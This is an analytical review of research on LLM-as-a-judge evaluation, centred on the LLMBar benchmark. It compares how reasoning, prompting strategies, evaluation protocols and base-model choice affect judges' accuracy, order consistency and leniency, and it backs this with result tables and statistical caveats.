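The models in LLMBar wrote brief explanations in response to an instruction in the prompt. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, usually by rewarding correct solutions to math and programming problems. This training gives the models practice at checking intermediate steps, so the poor results of CoT in 2023 do not necessarily apply to them. However, skill at solving problems might not carry over to judging other models' answers.

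Results from OpenAI's o1-mini were an early sign that it might. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the model using LLMBar's prompt with Rules. It scored 88.6% on the Adversarial set, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o, but did worse on the Natural set, with 92.5% compared with 97.5%. Both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a cleaner test, using small Qwen3 models whose trained reasoning can be switched on or off. The prompt stayed the same. The most relevant results are for Chat Hard, a category of the RewardBench test that consists mostly of LLMBar pairs. Accuracy in percent, averaged over both orders, was:

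| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 78.8 |

The 4B model's gain of almost 19 points is far too large to be luck. Its consistency under order swaps also rose, from 72.8% to 80.0%, whereas CoT made PaLM2 unstable. The researchers also had another model pad out the worse answers, and with reasoning on, consistency on Chat Hard in this test rose from 59.5% to 71.9%. This is evidence, at least for this model, against the worry that more reasoning means more attention to superficial qualities.

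Trained reasoning also outperformed the other aids in the study. With reasoning off, the 4B model scored 70.3% on Chat Hard when given a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 69.4% with seven worked examples and 68.9% with a written rubric. Reasoning took 1.9 times as much computation as the baseline, while the seven examples took 7.2 times as much. However, the smallest model barely benefited from reasoning and stayed below 50%.

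The effect of reasoning on small models depends on what they judge. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off across three collections. Accuracy improved most in mathematics and coding. The gains were limited on safety and factual knowledge, where accuracy sometimes fell. In the cases they examined, reasoning hurt when it widened the scope of the evaluation and brought in irrelevant considerations. For example, an evaluator might weigh how educational a formula is when the user wanted one number. The potential benefit of reasoning was also smaller for the larger models, which were already more accurate without it.

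The amount of reasoning a model does may matter less than whether it reasons at all. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, at low and medium reasoning effort. Changing the effort moved accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, moved by 2.3 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

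Reasoning could help only a little in this test. The judges were given the correct answer, so they mainly had to compare two answers, and every combination of model, prompt and effort gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 items. The researchers also never switched reasoning off. Their result is a good reason to try low effort when an answer key is available, but it is much weaker evidence about LLMBar pairs, where the evaluator has to work out for itself what the instruction requires.

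### Order and wording in 2026

Many evaluators still give a verdict without written reasoning, because it is fast and cheap. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested five open models this way on all 419 LLMBar pairs, with each model replying with a single letter. The models ranged from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each model judged every pair in both orders under three criteria, for a total of 30 judgments per pair across the five models. Under the standard criterion, the model had to choose the better or correct response. Under the strict criterion, a response with any material error should lose. Under the "evidence-first" criterion, the model had to check facts and compliance internally before choosing.

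In the original order with the standard criterion, the majority vote of the five models was wrong on 37.1% of held-out pairs. Adding judges had not solved the problem, partly because models can share a bias and agree on the wrong output. Ba and colleagues therefore estimated how risky each verdict was without using the labels. Their score combines the panel's uncertainty, how much each judge differs from the others, and how much the judgments shift when the order or the criterion changes.

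The majority was wrong on 23.8% of pairs in the half with the lowest risk scores, compared with 31.1% in the half with the least disagreement between judges. Sensitivity to order and wording may therefore provide information that a vote count misses, but the test does not separate its effect from that of the other two parts of the score, and each held-out set had only 83 pairs.

The score was much less useful on LLMBar pairs where the panel was confident. Among pairs where the panel's average probability for one output was at least 80%, the score ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

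## How much depends on the model and how much on the prompt

Zeng and colleagues write that the capacity of the base model "largely determines" an evaluator's accuracy, and that prompting strategies "also play a significant role". The first claim means that you can roughly predict an evaluator's accuracy if you know which model it uses. A better prompt could still remove a third of that model's errors, as it did for GPT-4.

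### The same change of prompt on five models

The table compares the plain prompt (Vanilla) with the combination of Rules, Metrics and Reference on the Adversarial set. "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the error rate under Vanilla. The last column is the percentage of pairs judged correctly in both orders.

| Base model | Vanilla | All three | Gain in points | Errors removed | Right in both orders |
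|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 82.8 | 9.7 | 36% | 67.6 → 76.9 |
| PaLM2 | 60.7 | 69.5 | 8.8 | 22% | 48.4 → 56.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 16% | 20.2 → 25.6 |
| ChatGPT | 32.0 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 10% | 8.9 → 13.7 |
| Falcon | 47.6 | 51.3 | 3.7 | 7% | 17.5 → 13.2 |

LLaMA-2 gained the most points, but GPT-4 lost the largest share of its errors, so which model benefited more depends on the measure. GPT-4 does better in the last column because almost all of its gain came from pairs it now judged correctly in both orders. About half of LLaMA-2's gain came from pairs it used to get wrong in both orders and now got wrong in only one. Falcon's accuracy rose even though it got fewer pairs right in both orders, because its verdicts became more dependent on position.

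The differences between models are much larger than any of these gains. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was about 41 points ahead of both ChatGPT and LLaMA-2. Even with the full combination, no other model reached GPT-4's plain-prompt score. PaLM2 came closest, falling 3.6 points short, which is within the margin of error. Rules alone, which accounted for most of GPT-4's improvement, lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 32.0% to 30.6%.

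### Sums and word counts

Two side tests in the LLMBar paper show how much the effect of a prompt can vary. One is the addition test. For 75 + 48 in base 9, the correct output works through the sum and reaches 134. The wrong output adds in base 10, reaches 123 and claims to have used base 9. The base-10 version uses the same pairs of outputs with the correct and wrong labels swapped.

The other test adds a lexical constraint to an ordinary instruction, such as using exactly 23 words, ending with "consequence" or avoiding the letter "f". Its 89 pairs set a weak model's answer that meets the constraint against a better-written answer that does not. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with Rules alone, then with all three strategies:

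| Base model | Base 9 | Base 10 | Lexical constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21.3 → 93.5 | 63.9 → 94.4 | 46.6 → 55.6 |
| PaLM2 | 55.6 → 52.8 | 46.3 → 92.6 | 19.1 → 29.2 |
| LLaMA-2 | 50.9 → 65.7 | 49.1 → 48.1 | 21.3 → 20.2 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 → 46.3 | 50.0 → 71.3 | 28.1 → 29.2 |
| Falcon | 50.0 → 50.0 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 37.6 → 47.8 |

On base-9 sums, which model scored higher depended on the prompt. With Rules alone, GPT-4 scored 29 points below ChatGPT, because GPT-4 usually chose the base-10 solution while ChatGPT always chose the answer in the same position. With all three strategies, GPT-4 scored 47 points above ChatGPT. The model still limited how much the prompt could help. PaLM2 improved greatly in base 10 but not at all in base 9, presumably because it could do ordinary addition but not base-9 addition.

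Reference answers seemed a more likely cause of GPT-4's gain than the generated questions, but the choice of sums makes this uncertain. Zeng and colleagues deliberately chose base-9 sums that GPT-4 had got wrong with four or fewer worked examples. GPT-4's own reference answers may often have been wrong too. If so, the generated questions may have helped by emphasizing the base.

The prompt could help much less on the lexical test, because a reference answer of exactly 23 words doesn't help the evaluator count the words in the two outputs, whereas a reference answer to a sum contains the number to look for. GPT-4's 55.6% is not clearly above chance, given a margin of about ±10 points on 89 pairs.

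### Twenty-five models and fifteen protocols

Five models are too few to establish how prompts and models interact in general, so Liu and colleagues tested 25 open models on four datasets, using 15 "evaluation protocols", their term for prompting strategies. Six protocols came from LLMBar. Seven were more elaborate, including debates between roles, aspect-by-aspect comparisons, and PREPAIR, in which the model analyses each output separately before comparing them. The last two took majority votes, one over nine samples of chain-of-thought reasoning and the other over five of the LLMBar protocols.

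The table gives the lowest and highest averages in percent. Each model's average covers all 15 protocols, and each protocol's average covers all 25 models.

| Dataset | Models | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 44.6 to 94.1 | 68.0 to 77.1 |
| LLMBar Adversarial | 36.3 to 81.3 | 40.8 to 61.8 |
| MT-Bench | 53.8 to 82.2 | 65.7 to 72.5 |
| InstruSum | 54.4 to 80.0 | 61.6 to 66.2 |
| All four | 50.3 to 84.2 | 60.8 to 67.9 |

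The range across models is almost five times the range across protocols overall, but only about twice as large on the Adversarial set. Elaborate protocols did not reliably help. On average, seven of the 14 alternatives were significantly better than the base protocol and six were significantly worse. The base protocol already contains LLMBar's rules, so the study does not measure any gain from adding rules to a plain prompt.

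Some models also gained much more than the average. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.9% on the Adversarial set with the base protocol to 69.4% with its best one, slightly above the 67.7% that Qwen-2.5-72B, a model nine times its size, scored with the base protocol. Qwen-2.5-72B reached 81.3% with its own best protocol, so it was still ahead when each model used its best protocol.

Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.983 between the models' accuracy with the base protocol and their average accuracy across all protocols. A developer can therefore pick a good base model by testing the candidates with one reasonable prompt. Prompts could still have a large effect, because a prompt that added ten points to every model would leave the ranking unchanged. A high correlation is also easier to get when the models' accuracy ranges from random guessing to 84%. Models of similar ability did change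 places. Llama-3-70B was ahead of Qwen-2-72B with the base protocol (79.6% against 79.3%) and behind it on average (78.5% against 79.1%).

### Do weaker models gain more?

Weaker models tended to gain more points from their best protocol, with a rank correlation of −0.455 between a model's accuracy with the base protocol and its gain. But strong models have less room to improve. Llama-3.1-405B gained 3.2 points, removing 21% of its errors, while Gemma-2B gained 3.6 points, removing 7%. Recalculating the correlation from the published tables with the share of errors removed instead of points gives about +0.42, so the relationship reverses, as it did with GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

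The way the researchers calculated the gains also inflates them. For each dataset, they took the best of 14 alternatives and measured its gain on the same pairs. If all the protocols were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best of 14 would still beat the base protocol by about 1.7 standard errors on average. On the 100 Natural pairs, that is about 8 points for a model at 60% accuracy and 4 points for one at 94%. The real inflation is smaller because the protocols share many errors. But scores near 50% are noisier, so the inflation is larger for weak models and would make them appear to gain more even if they did not.

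Some of the gains, such as Llama-2-7B's rise from 42.5% to 66.0% on the Natural set, are too large to be luck. A fair estimate of the typical gain would require choosing each model's protocol on one set of pairs and measuring the gain on another.

The best protocol also depended on the model. PREPAIR had the highest average and worked best for the ten weakest models, while the combination of Metrics and Reference did better with the ten strongest. PREPAIR came seventh when Liu and colleagues ranked the protocols by their best score with any model.

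### When a prompt helps one model and hurts another

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested nine prompting strategies on four open models, with texts in 27 languages, and collected more than a million ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The choice of model accounted for 8.7% of the variance in the ratings and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from their interaction, meaning that the effect of a strategy differed between models. The interaction accounted for about as much variance as the model on question answering (24.7% against 25.1%) and for more in mathematics (29.7% against 22.2%).

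Translating the judging instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 points but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Averaging these two changes would understate the strategy's effect on each model.

Most of these texts were human-written references, so the variance figures measure differences in how generous the ratings were, not in how accurate they were. Average ratings above 4.5 on some tasks also left little room for differences between strategies. Gemma 3 gave unusually low ratings under the simplest prompt, averaging 2.29 on question answering, which probably accounts for some of the interaction between model and prompt.

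A smaller part of the study tests validity by comparing the models' ratings of translations involving African languages with human ratings. Aya's correlation with the human ratings was 0.219 when the instructions were in the language of the text and 0.404 when the prompt gave it an evaluator's role. With the role prompt, the correlations for all four models were between 0.366 and 0.423, so the choice of prompt made more difference to Aya's result than the choice among the four models did.

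Percentages of variance don't generalize well across studies because they depend on which models the researchers include. The LLMBar tables give Adversarial accuracy for five models under eight shared strategies. The model accounts for about 97% of the variation, the strategy for 2%, and the interaction and noise for the rest. If we keep only LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT, which are similarly weak, the model accounts for 34% and the strategy for 50%. A study that includes both very good and very bad judges will almost always find that the model accounts for most of the variation, but for a developer choosing between two comparable models, the strategy can matter more.

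In *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026), chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting had opposite effects on two models of the same size. On JudgeBench, which tests judgments of objective correctness, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 58.5% to 66.7% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 49.6% to 37.4%. CoT had also helped some models and hurt others in the LLMBar experiments.

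### Equal accuracy, different errors

Prompts can change the kind of error a model makes without changing how many it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested prompts at three levels of detail on their ten reasoning models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The shortest gave a minimal instruction, while the longest added principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. Average accuracy in marking the 600 answers was 96.5%. Switching the prompt changed accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 for switching the model.

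Changing the model moved leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting wrong answers, by 23.2 points on average, compared with 18.1 for changing the prompt. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, but this drop involves few verdicts. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 items, so about 17 wrong acceptances would become 11, and about six more correct answers would be rejected. The drop matters if the verdicts serve as a reward in training, because accepting wrong answers then teaches the wrong behaviour.

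The researchers conclude that the model is the main source of variance across their tasks, but their rating experiments support this less clearly. When the models rated how toxic sentences were, changing the rating scale moved the average error by 0.19 points on a seven-point range. Changing the model or the prompt's level of detail each moved it by 0.15. The scale is part of the prompt, so on this task one part of the prompt had a larger average effect than the model. Most of the added error came from a scale of −3 to 3, perhaps because the models took zero to mean "neutral".

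The researchers based most of the final labels in the marking task on agreement among the judges themselves, which may overstate the judges' accuracy. On the 47 items where the judges disagreed most, changing the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts, while changing the prompt reversed 17.5%.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer material in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* The judges decided whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work met a single requirement. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers compared their default prompt with a flexible version, which told judges to accept equivalent wording, and a strict one, which told them to pass only work that fully met the requirement.

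They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. In the coding part, the strict prompt raised the scores of the two weakest of the six models tested, Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5. But it lowered the score of the strongest, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2 points, and Kimi K2.6 was the most sensitive model on research reports. With these exceptions, only six models, and a fifth of the data, the experiment doesn't establish a general trend. The results are better evidence that developers should test a strict prompt on the model they plan to use.

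Strong models can also differ in ways that don't show up in an overall score. Peng and colleagues found that Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared at most about a fifth of their errors. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but more permissive on research reports.

### The test changes the answer

Zeng and colleagues also ran their evaluators on three older collections, FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench. Models and prompts that scored very differently on LLMBar's Adversarial set had similar scores on these collections. A researcher using only the older collections could reasonably have concluded that neither the prompt nor the model mattered much.

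Noisy labels explain part of this. If each label is right with probability $q$, independently of the evaluator's errors, an evaluator with true accuracy $a$ will have a measured accuracy of

$$a q + (1-a)(1-q).$$

The measured gap between two evaluators is then $2q-1$ times the true gap. If two annotators err independently, the 63% human agreement reported for MT-Bench implies that $q$ is about 0.755, which would shrink a true gap of 20 points to about 10. Zeng and colleagues used majority votes as labels for MT-Bench, which should reduce the noise somewhat.

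Noise is only part of the explanation. In Liu and colleagues' tests with the base protocol, GPT-4 was 43 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Adversarial set but only 9 points ahead on MT-Bench. Halving the 43-point gap to account for noise would still leave about 22 points. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of pairs, because LLMBar selects wrong answers that look good. On ordinary pairs, a weak judge can do fairly well by preferring polished writing, since better answers are often better written.

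### LLMBar scores in 2026

The old differences are harder to see with current models, even on LLMBar. In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* reported a score of 91.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning on, at $4.19 per thousand judgments. This is close to the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored on all 419 items in the study by Yang, Hou and Yang. The paper's comparison gives a single LLMBar figure for Opus, so it is not directly comparable to GPT-4's 82.8% on the Adversarial set.

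Across all 419 pairs, GPT-4 scored 76.5% in 2023 with the plain prompt and 87.2% with all three strategies. GLM-5.1 scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-4 with the plain prompt but only 2.8 points higher than GPT-4 with the best prompt, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts. It is also a poor measure of overall progress, because scores on LLMBar are nearing the maximum. An evaluator at 91% on the full set gets about 36 pairs wrong, and some of those may have debatable labels, like the one for the nickname item.

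Small models still have plenty of room to improve. *VERA* adapts the judge itself instead of rewriting the prompt. Compared with the stronger baseline for each judge, it raised Adversarial accuracy from 59.6% to 65.0% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and from 57.1% to 70.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger judge still scores below the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with the plain prompt.
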